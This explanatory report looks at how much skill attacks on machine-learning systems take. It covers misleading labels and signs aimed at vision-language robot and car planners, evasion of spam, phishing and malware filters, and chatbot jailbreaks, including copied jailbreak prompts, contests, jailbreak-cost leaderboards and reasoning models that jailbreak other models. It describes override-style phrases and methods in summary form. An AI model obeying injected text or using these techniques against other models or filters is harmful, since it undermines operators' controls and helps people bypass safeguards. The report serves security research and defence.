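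Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. A program printed a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ordinary pictures, and the team counted how often the model gave the matching wrong answer. "Trash" produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2%, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5%. The team had searched for words that worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. They still thought anyone could carry out the attack, "including six year olds". That seems fair for someone who has already heard that the model responds to written labels.

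CLIP chooses between descriptions that the user supplies, and it makes this mistake much less often when one of those descriptions mentions a piece of paper stuck to the object.

Newer models still have the weakness. *SCAM* (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels and found that the labels misled leading models that combine vision with language. Models with a larger language component were less vulnerable. It also found that words added by software had much the same effect as real handwriting, which makes the 2021 figures more convincing.

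### Signs that give orders to robots

A label can make a model name the wrong object. Some experimental robots and cars use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together and writes out a plan. Because such a model also follows instructions, a sign with a written order on it may affect what the robot or car does. This is a form of indirect prompt injection.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this with printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They wrote 20 notes of four kinds:

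- labels that suggested a different basket
- new sorting rules
- messages that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system
- direct contradictions of the user's command

A harmless greeting served as a control. With three arrangements of the table, three versions of the command, three models and ten repeats, this made 5,670 trials.

The notes achieved the attacker's aim in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Writing such a note is level 0. When the attack worked, the models' explanations of their plans nearly always mentioned the note, but models also often mentioned a note and still followed the user. Telling the model in advance to ignore text in the scene greatly reduced the attack's success rate, though a robot that ignores all text may be unable to read a label it needs.

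These percentages are less precise than 5,670 trials might suggest, because there were only 63 different photographs and the ten repeats used the same photograph with the model's randomness turned down. No robot moved during the tests, so they didn't show whether a bad plan would fail or cause damage. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were several generations old by the time the study appeared.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found in *CHAI* that a plain sign did not reliably fool a driving system that ran on GPT-4o. When a person held up a sign telling the car to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, the system correctly stopped. When the team changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the system chose to drive on. The team therefore wrote a program to search for the best wording, colours, size and position. Its signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of driving tests, 72.8% of simulated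 drone landings and 95.5% of tests in which a drone had to pick out a target. The best result on a small real robot car was at least 87%.

Designing that program was level 3, and running the published code is level 2. The attacker must also be able to query the target model beforehand and know the instructions its operator gave it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes cruder ways to strengthen a sign, such as starting it with a warning or with a phrase that cancels earlier instructions. These take no calculation, so an amateur could try them.

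Burbano and colleagues tested research systems, not cars on sale. They point out that written orders cannot work on simpler vision software, which recognises signs but doesn't follow instructions. The effect of such signs on the road will therefore depend on how far carmakers let vision-language models make driving decisions.

### Cones, phones and salt

Some people have exploited the rules a system follows without studying its model. In 2017 the artist James Bridle drew two circles in salt on the ground, a solid one inside a dashed one. A car with a vision system that Bridle had built drove in and could not drive out. The software correctly recognised the lines as road markings. Bridle only needed to know that drivers may cross a dashed line but not a solid one.

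In 2020 another artist, Simon Weckert, pulled a handcart containing 99 phones slowly through Berlin, and Google Maps showed heavy traffic on nearly empty streets. Google estimates traffic from the movement of phones, so the cart looked like a queue of cars. Like Bridle's trick, this one produced a familiar signal by unusual means, though it didn't involve a camera.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed driverless taxis placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped until somebody removed the cone. Stopping is a sensible response to an object on the bonnet, but it lets anyone with a cone take a car out of service and perhaps block the street. A more accurate vision model would not necessarily solve this, because there really is a cone on the car.

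### Faces and identity fraud

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described a fraud against a government tax system that was more elaborate than the wigs used against ID.me. Two people bought photographs and personal details, used an app to make the faces nod and blink, and played the videos into the identity check through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The attack is level 1 because they could buy the tools ready-made, although somebody else needed more skill to modify the phone.

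The table compares the skill needed to find each attack with the skill needed to repeat it.

| Attack | Skill to find | Skill to repeat | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | 3 | 1 with a finished pattern for the same model, otherwise 3 | Researchers |
| Road stickers (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | 3 | 1 | Researchers |
| Tape on a speed-limit sign (McAfee) | 3 | 1 | Researchers |
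| Patterned clothing | 3 | 1 | Researchers and shoppers |
| Handwritten label (Goh and colleagues) | 3, though a guess might do | 0 | Researchers |
| Plain note to a robot (Samarakoon and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| Computed sign (Burbano and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | Researchers |
| Handcart of phones | 0 | 0 | An artist |
| Cone on a driverless taxi | 0 | 0 | Activists |
| Wig at an identity check | 0 | 0 | A fraudster |
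| Animated photographs | 2 or 3 | 1 | Fraudsters |

Fraudsters have an easier task than people who want to avoid street cameras, because fraudsters hold the camera themselves, choose the lighting, angle and moment, and may get several tries. Someone walking through a city in a patterned sweater to avoid recognition controls none of this, and may never find out that a camera has recognised them.

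## How do spammers, phishers and malware authors get past machine-learning filters?

Spammers, phishers and malware authors mostly use simple tricks to get past machine-learning filters. They add harmless text to a message or file, blur a company's logo, or show the filter a different page from the one their victims see. Filters are a better source of evidence about real attackers than cars or street cameras, because criminals make money when something gets through, which gives them a reason to try every day.

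### Adding harmless text

A simple spam filter gives each word a score, adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 5, an advert for fake pills scores 9, and each word that is common in honest mail scores −0.5. The spammer can bring the total down to 5 by adding eight such words, without changing the advert. Spammers were padding messages like this long before deep learning. The trick is level 0, since anyone can guess that some words look more innocent than others.

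A sender who can see a filter's scores doesn't have to guess what will get through. The email security company Proofpoint put its filter's scores in email headers, the technical lines that most people never read. According to *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE's official record of the flaw, an attacker could collect these scores and use them to build a copy of the filter. AVID (2023), a database of AI flaws, reports that researchers did this and used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the real system missed.

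Building the copy was level 3 work, but running the code the researchers published is level 2. Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly use this spam engine alongside another scoring service, so fooling the engine might not be enough to get an email delivered.

In July 2019 two experts at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a similar attack on Cylance's antivirus software. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they analysed the product's engine and model and found a strong bias towards files linked to one video game. When they added selected pieces of text to the end of a malicious file, the software classified it as harmless. This worked on all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. SecurityWeek put the second figure at over 83%,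 while Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests.

Finding the bias took expertise, but CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that unsophisticated attackers could use it to disguise any program file they had, because they only needed to append text. That made the attack level 1, though it may not have stayed at that level for long. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, announced that it had fixed its cloud-based scoring and would update the software on customers' machines within days. It added that the trick got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

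### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many academic attacks on filters use gradients to find the change that most affects a model's answer, as Lohn's team did with the photograph of Healy Hall. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals use simpler tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

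The paper grew out of a seminar in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incidents involving adversarial examples. They then examined three cases from industry: Facebook's spam filter, a commercial phishing detector and a hacking contest.

### Facebook's spam filter

Facebook's system combines machine learning with other methods in four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as a flood of slightly different messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach.

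Facebook's layered design hinders the black-box attacks in research papers, which may need hundreds of queries and a clear answer to each. A spammer who sends hundreds of variations may trigger the first layer. Facebook's response also depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so the spammer may not know which message caused it, or even that a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions get past the whole system, and that these take huge effort.

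One team member worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. That gave the team inside knowledge, but it also means the evidence for how well the system works comes partly from the company that runs it.

### Blurred logos on phishing pages

Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or other private data, often through a fake copy of a company's login page. A security company supplied data from a detector that uses deep learning to spot these copies. In July 2022, the detector gave about 9,000 phishing pages scores so close to its threshold that experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

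The team then studied 100 pages that the detector had handled poorly, and two researchers tried to work out why. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common features were a company name in an unusual style (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the company's name (16) or its logo (13), stretched the logo (11) or put a pattern in the background (8). Anyone who can edit a picture could make most of these changes.

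It is less clear whether the phishers made these crude pages to beat the detector. A blurry logo could be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and only the page's maker knows which. If many of the flaws were accidental, the case still shows that crude pages can confuse a modern detector, but it is weaker evidence of how criminals plan their attacks.

The sample may also leave out the most skilful attackers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a similar commercial detector works. It compares a page with the real pages of known brands and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It blocks pages with high scores, treats those with low scores as harmless, and sends the rest to staff. An expert could therefore use gradients to push a page's score so low that staff would never check it. The team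 found no sign of gradients in its sample, but admits that it cannot yet prove that real attackers don't use them.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) partly fills this gap with a manual examination of 6,000 detection failures. It also found fairly simple strategies, and it reports that leaving out the logo is enough to defeat detectors that identify a brand by its logo. But the study tested research models, which criminals had little reason to target.

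Some of the 9,000 pages may not have reached a victim, although later papers call them "evasions" or "false negatives". According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case, other parts of the company's system identified the phishing sites that the model missed.

### A contest to fool seven models

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) is the organiser's account of the third case, a public contest held that year. Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get each one past seven increasingly difficult models. They could rewrite a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser. Each success earned one point, and ties went to whoever had queried the models less.

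Four of the nine entrants scored the maximum of 70 points. The top three used 320, 343 and 608 queries, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 that CUJO AI's own testers had needed, even though the testers knew something about the system's internals. Another entrant made 110,222 queries and scored three points. In that case, repeated attempts did not make up for a lack of skill, even though the contest allowed far more attempts than a real service probably would.

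The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, noticed that the leader had used only 343 queries, too few for the standard attack methods. They instead disguised each page's code and mixed it with a passage from the Bible. The models received something closer to ordinary text, and the browser rebuilt the page when it opened. The third-place contestant hid the code inside a harmless page from a well-known website.

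According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both contestants relied only on their knowledge of the field, not gradients. This supports the claim in the paper's title, but it is poor evidence about unskilled attackers. The contestants didn't need to understand machine learning, but they had to know a lot about how browsers work, and CUJO AI expected a full solution to take a few days of intense effort. Someone else could repeat a finished trick at level 1 if its creator released a tool that applied it to any page.

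The contest also showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-place contestant used almost twice as many and submitted first.

### Counting the cost

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by all the resources it requires, including people's time. A criminal will choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and a company with a limited budget should start with the attacks that criminals are most likely to use. A defence that stops only attackers with little knowledge can still be worth having, because such attackers are more common. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with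 no obvious mark in common, not calculating an adversarial example.

Academic papers rarely measure this. The team found 88 papers about attacks on machine learning among the 1,549 published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although working systems such as Facebook's also use simpler models and ordinary rules. Only three gave a cost in money, counting only expenses, and none measured human effort. Most papers on attacks counted queries, and by that measure the slowest of the contest's leading teams would have looked the most efficient.

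The argument is convincing for an attacker who works alone, but less so for attacks that others can copy. Skylight Cyber's experts did nearly all the work of the Cylance attack, and a company that dismisses such an attack as taking too much effort may be unprepared once somebody publishes it. Estimates of effort should therefore separate finding an attack from repeating it, as ENISA's do for smartcards.

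Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, tried to measure the cost of evasion directly. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, which describes each site by 30 features. Each feature has the value −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it looks legitimate. The team trained four kinds of model and then searched for the cheapest set of changes that would make a model accept a phishing site it had caught:

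MEC(x) = the lowest C(x → x′) for which f(x′) = legitimate

Here x is the original site, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and C is the total cost of the changes. Changes that a phisher can make within a day, such as getting a free security certificate, add 1 to C for each step up the scale. Changes that take weeks or more, such as making a web address look long established, add 4 per step. The distinction matters because phishing sites are usually short-lived. Allagan and colleagues cite research that found a median lifetime of under 21 hours.

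All four models looked very accurate in ordinary tests, but the median effort score for evading each one was 2. A phisher could typically escape by switching one easy-to-change feature from suspicious to legitimate, or by moving two such features one step each. More than 80% of the changes involved just three features. A more complex model did not raise the median, because the phishers' easiest options stayed the same.

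Allagan and colleagues also state this as a theorem. If at least half of the phishing sites that a model catches can escape through one change of cost c, then the median cost of escape is at most c. This is true almost by definition, so the measurements are more informative. They suggest that developers should remove features that are easy to fake or make them harder to fake. Removing only some of them may not help, because when the team cut the list to eight features, most of them hard to change, but kept the security certificate, the median cost was still 2.

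These figures probably make evasion look easier than it is. The team changed numbers in a dataset, not real pages, where one edit may affect several features or make the page less convincing. The search also found the lowest-cost route automatically, and the cost excludes the time a phisher would spend finding it. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested 12 attacks on phishing detectors and found a smaller effect. Realistic attacks that needed few resources worsened detection by only 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. Even a small drop could be profitable for a criminal who runs thousands of pages, but it doesn't show that almost anyone can beat these filters.

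### Do altered pages still fool people?

A phishing page has to fool its victim as well as the filter, and a change that gets it past the filter could make the victim suspicious. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the US, each of whom saw seven real pages and eight phishing pages. Half of the people saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw altered ones. Four of the altered pages came from the 100 that had caused problems for the commercial detector, and the team had made the other four to get past a detector of its own.

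People recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the altered pages from real criminals. Among the pages the researchers made, people recognised 85% of those with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with extra pictures at the bottom, a visible password or a new background. Those lower rates were no better than chance and about the same as for ordinary phishing. Very few mentioned the new background as a reason for suspicion, even though it was the largest visual change.

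The criminals' altered pages fooled people 37% of the time, against 49% for ordinary phishing pages, but this loss is small compared with the gain from getting past a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of ordinary phishing pages, as the team's own detector did. If 1,000 people click on a link to an ordinary page, 20 see it and about ten believe it. An altered page has to reach only 27 people to fool the same number, so it fools more people than an ordinary page unless the filter blocks more than about 97% of altered pages.

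The participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home. They also saw only screenshots without web addresses, which removed a possible clue. The difference between the two kinds of page may also come from generally poor workmanship rather than from the changes that confused the detector.

Draganovic and colleagues avoided the first problem by telling 126 participants that their survey was about how people see websites. The survey showed 18 phishing pages that a commercial detector had not blocked automatically and asked whether each was "a webpage of a popular brand". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was about 4, and around 4.5 for the first five pages. IT experts did no better than others at the start. But participants could agree just because a page showed a famous logo, so the answers don't prove that they would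 have typed in a password. The researchers also chose the pages from a set that was mostly poor fakes and put the most convincing ones first.

### Keeping the page away from the filter

Some phishers avoid the model altogether. *CrawlPhish* examined 112,005 phishing sites from mid-2018 to mid-2019 and found that 35,067 of them (31.3%) used code in the page to hide their content from the programs security companies use to inspect websites, a technique called cloaking. Cloaking would work equally well against a filter made of hand-written rules, so it isn't strictly an attack on machine learning. But it is much stronger evidence of what criminals do than 100 pages with odd logos, because the sample is large and code that hides a page is hard to write by accident.

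Writing cloaking code takes programming skill, but using it may not. *CrawlPhish* traced how the developers of particular phishing kits changed their code over time. A kit is a ready-made package for setting up a fake site, so somebody who buys one with cloaking built in is working at level 1.

Cloaking and similar methods were still a problem in 2025. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined phishing messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all of the recipient company's security layers, and the researchers describe sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. The sample includes only messages that employees recognised as suspicious, so it may miss the most convincing ones.

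Recent papers have not overturned the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but they add little independent support for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats the claim and cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a commercial malware detector, but acknowledges that a criminal could do something similar by trying random changes and keeping the best one each time. The lack of evidence that criminals use gradients is therefore little reassurance to a company whose filter lets outsiders try as often as they like.

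### Filters that use language models

Language models have probably changed which tricks work, but some simple tricks still do. A language model can recognise a fake PayPal login from the words on the page, even if the logo is blurry or missing, but not if cloaking hides the page from it. Running a large model on every email or web page is also expensive, so companies have good reason to reserve it for the few cases that cheaper layers leave undecided, as Facebook did with deep learning.

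People noticed typing errors most in Yuan and colleagues' study, but phishers who write poor English can use a chatbot to correct them. A filter based on a language model is also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. People have already tried this attack on AI systems that review advertisements, using hidden text.

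## How much skill does it take to make a chatbot break its rules?

Making a chatbot write something embarrassing often takes no skill. Getting dependable help with a weapon or a cyberattack is harder, though how much harder depends on the model. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some leading models were broken by combined techniques that anyone can find online, while others took experts hours to break. Attackers can also use another language model to do part of the work.

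### Why ordinary language is enough

Anyone who can write can at least try to make a chatbot break its rules, because a chatbot responds to ordinary sentences. Someone who wants to fool a camera or a malware filter has to work out what the model responds to.

A chatbot receives more than the user's message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the other parts: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, and the descriptions and results of any tools. Software joins all of these into a single run of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, but training does not guarantee that it will. A bank's website, by contrast, checks passwords with code that customers cannot change by typing.

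Developers can't show a model every harmful request, so they train it to refuse examples and hope that it will treat similar requests the same way. A request in verse, or one spread over several messages, may differ too much from the examples for the model to refuse it. Rescorla adds that free-form text is hard to check against a policy. A chatbot's replies to the same request also vary, so someone who gets a refusal can ask again or reword the request. Honest users do this as well, because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests. Rescorla gives the example of a user who pleads that they will lose their job if the model doesn't help.

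Keeping the rules secret doesn't solve the problem. Rescorla points to a public collection of system prompts that people have extracted from popular chatbots, and to advice from the security project OWASP that operators should not treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security.

### Three early incidents

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, in some cases just by asking it to repeat them. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack.

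In September 2022 Twitter users took over a bot belonging to remoteli.io, a company that promoted remote work. The bot used the language model GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. After users told it to ignore its instructions, it claimed responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. This was direct prompt injection, a term that came into use the same month.

In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every offer binding. The chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a new SUV. The dealer did not sell the car at that price, and it withdrew the chatbot.

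All three attacks were level 0. They mainly embarrassed the companies, although Tay also exposed other users to abuse. The damage stayed small partly because these bots could only produce text. The same trick could cost a dealer money if its chatbot could issue contracts.

### What public contests have measured

Contests are better evidence than famous incidents because the organisers also record the attempts that failed. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight companies. According to Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, judges accepted about 15% of the conversations as successful. Not all of these were jailbreaks. Participants could also score by getting a model to state false facts or make arithmetic mistakes, which models of that period sometimes did even when nobody was trying to make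 them.

HackAPrompt, an online contest held the same year, focused on direct prompt injection. Contestants mostly had to make a model ignore its instructions and write a set phrase. The organisers, Schulhoff and colleagues, reported that more than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three models. About 8% of the prompts in the practice area worked, compared with 83% of formal submissions. The 8% figure is the better measure of difficulty, since people mostly submitted prompts they had already seen work.

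*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, which Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. The average contestant made about 900 attempts and succeeded about 31 times. The success rate per session was 12.7% overall, 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent, and much higher for indirect injection. Contestants eventually got every model to break every rule the contest tested.

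These rates probably make the attacks look easier than they would be for a casual user. Contestants chose to take part, got immediate feedback and had money to gain. A casual user who made 900 attempts on a commercial chatbot might also lose their account.

The contests still show that successful attackers don't need to know machine learning. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. That is still level 0, though it took a talent for persuasion. One exceptional person's success is little evidence of what an average person could do.

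Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first competition, in September 2024, often broke Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day. Fredrikson says the work has since become more technical, largely because contestants now have to set up attacks on agents as well as chat. But he thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan recruits testers through these contests, which gives it a reason to make the work sound open to beginners.

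### Copying a jailbreak

People who can't invent a jailbreak can copy one. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The most effective prompts worked about 95% of the time on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. At that time, anyone who found one of these prompts could carry out a level 1 attack.

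Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well now, because developers can read the same forums as attackers and companies block prompts that circulate widely. The underlying ideas last longer, so they mostly rewrote published methods instead of copying the wording. Rewriting takes slightly more skill than copying because it requires some understanding of why a trick works.

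Some attacks need very little rewriting. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, one template with a blank space for the harmful task got three older Gemini models to break between 45% and 58% of the rules tested. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones. When the researchers replayed a selection of the contest's best attacks, a single attempt broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. A beginner with a good collection of attacks could do much better than the average contestant, at least until developers respond.

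It is much less clear how many people use copied jailbreaks. Researchers can count the prompts on a forum, but only the chatbot companies can see how often somebody pastes one in.

### Experts need longer against some models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known evidence that jailbreaking has become harder. The institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

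The two systems differed in the kind of work required as well as the time. Experts broke the first with a publicly known weakness, so an amateur could perhaps have done the same. To break the second, they had to devise a new attack, which is level 3. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours, which is plausible, but it did not measure this.

Two systems are also too few to establish a general trend, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of testers, contrasted five hours to jailbreak a system for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation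 in resistance. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered more.

In 2026, experts could still break a chatbot's rules within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

If an expert published an attack that took seven hours to develop, others could repeat it in minutes until the company blocked it. Testers who report attacks privately, as the institute does when it works with developers, give the company time to block them.

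### What a jailbreak costs, by model

Timm and colleagues, whose leaderboard comes from the non-profit FAR.AI, measured how much expertise helps attackers. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These included role-play, false claims of authority, ways of encoding text and fixed follow-up messages. A program then combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

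The team ran these attacks on leading models in June and July 2026. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the team found.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
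|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But 6% was enough for an attacker with a program that produced random combinations to succeed without the expert. The expert also had most success in the same areas as the random attacks, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

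The low prices, including roughly $58 for a level 1 or level 2 attack, apply only to somebody who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and building it was the harder work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, points out that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. But they would still have to assemble the blocks and test the combinations. Some of the blocks also change the system prompt or insert invented earlier turns, which developers can do through a programming interface but ordinary chat users usually cannot.

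The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are encouraging but don't prove that either model is secure. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of breaking either model rather than an observed price, since 1,000 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also didn't test attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to work better against well-defended models.

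A newer version isn't always safer either. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said of the Gemini findings that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the test did not fully assess the model's security. Both points are reasonable, but they don't explain why two competitors' models withstood the same attacks.

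### Models that jailbreak other models

FAR.AI's random attacks were fixed in advance. A person can instead read each refusal and try a different approach. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could do the same without human help.

The team gave four reasoning models instructions and a harmful request to pursue. For each of 70 requests, each model held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, for a total of 2,520 conversations. The attacking models usually began with harmless messages and gradually moved towards the request. They relied heavily on flattery, and often presented the request as educational or hypothetical.

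The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It doesn't mean that 97% of conversations succeeded. The results for individual models varied widely:

- Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of the 70 requests, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for DeepSeek-V3.
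- Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer to 63 requests from at least one target. Qwen3 235B managed only nine, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target.

Two control experiments suggest that the attacks succeeded because of the attackers' reasoning. When the team sent the requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target gave top-scoring answers to only three of the 70 requests. A model without special training in reasoning, given the same instructions as the four attackers, got the highest score in four of 900 replies.

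Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become an inexpensive activity open to non-experts. This is fair for someone who already has good instructions for the attacking model. The team needed extensive testing to write its own, but someone who copied them could in principle run the attack by hand, passing messages between two chat windows, which would be level 1. The attacking model also has to carry out the attack, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped after detecting that it had obtained harmful material.

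The team reduced the problem by adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then succeeded with only five of 900 messages. This test covered ten of the requests, and the team didn't measure whether the reminder made the target less useful to honest users.

Later tests suggest that developers have made more progress against fixed tricks than against adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models' resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on one set of fixed jailbreaks but 20 against PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on another. Grok 4.1 fell from 99 to 38, GPT-5 from 99 to 75, and Claude-4.5 from nearly 100 to 96. A user with only a list of old jailbreaks would have got little from any of these models, but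 could have done well against some of them by running PAIR.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two newer models with 7,826 harmful requests and found the same pattern. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds.

Experts have also automated attacks on the best-defended systems. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against them. Timm and colleagues consider such searches powerful but resource-intensive, because each one needs many queries to the live model. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another approach, in which researchers train a small model to find jailbreaks.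 These small models have broken much larger ones. Devising either kind of attack is still level 3 work.

Better defences have made some models harder to break, while automation has reduced how much of the work a person has to do. Automation helps unskilled attackers mainly against less protected models, but they can choose which model to attack.

### Embarrassing output and dangerous help

A single bad reply is enough for an embarrassing screenshot, but a person planning serious harm may need accurate answers to many questions in a row. Davies distinguishes a chatbot that makes one toxic remark from a universal jailbreak, which is a method for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. The remoteli.io bot's remark about Challenger is an example of the former, so it is almost no evidence of how hard it is to get help with a biological weapon.

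Companies also protect dangerous subjects with more than refusal training. The security company NeuralTrust describes several extra layers around GPT-5.6:

- One program monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause the answer for a further check.
- A fast filter looks for conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and passes them to a second model that decides whether to block the reply.
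- OpenAI can act against the accounts of people who misuse the model, and reserves its most sensitive abilities for vetted users.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. An amateur working alone can't match that effort, though the amount of searching doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

These layers hinder an unskilled attacker in different ways. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer may still fail if a separate filter flags the answer as dangerous. Account bans can interrupt somebody who needs dozens of answers, but they do little about a single embarrassing reply, which the user can post online straight away. The extra filters often cover only a few subjects, which helps explain why Davies's team needed hours for biology and minutes for other topics.

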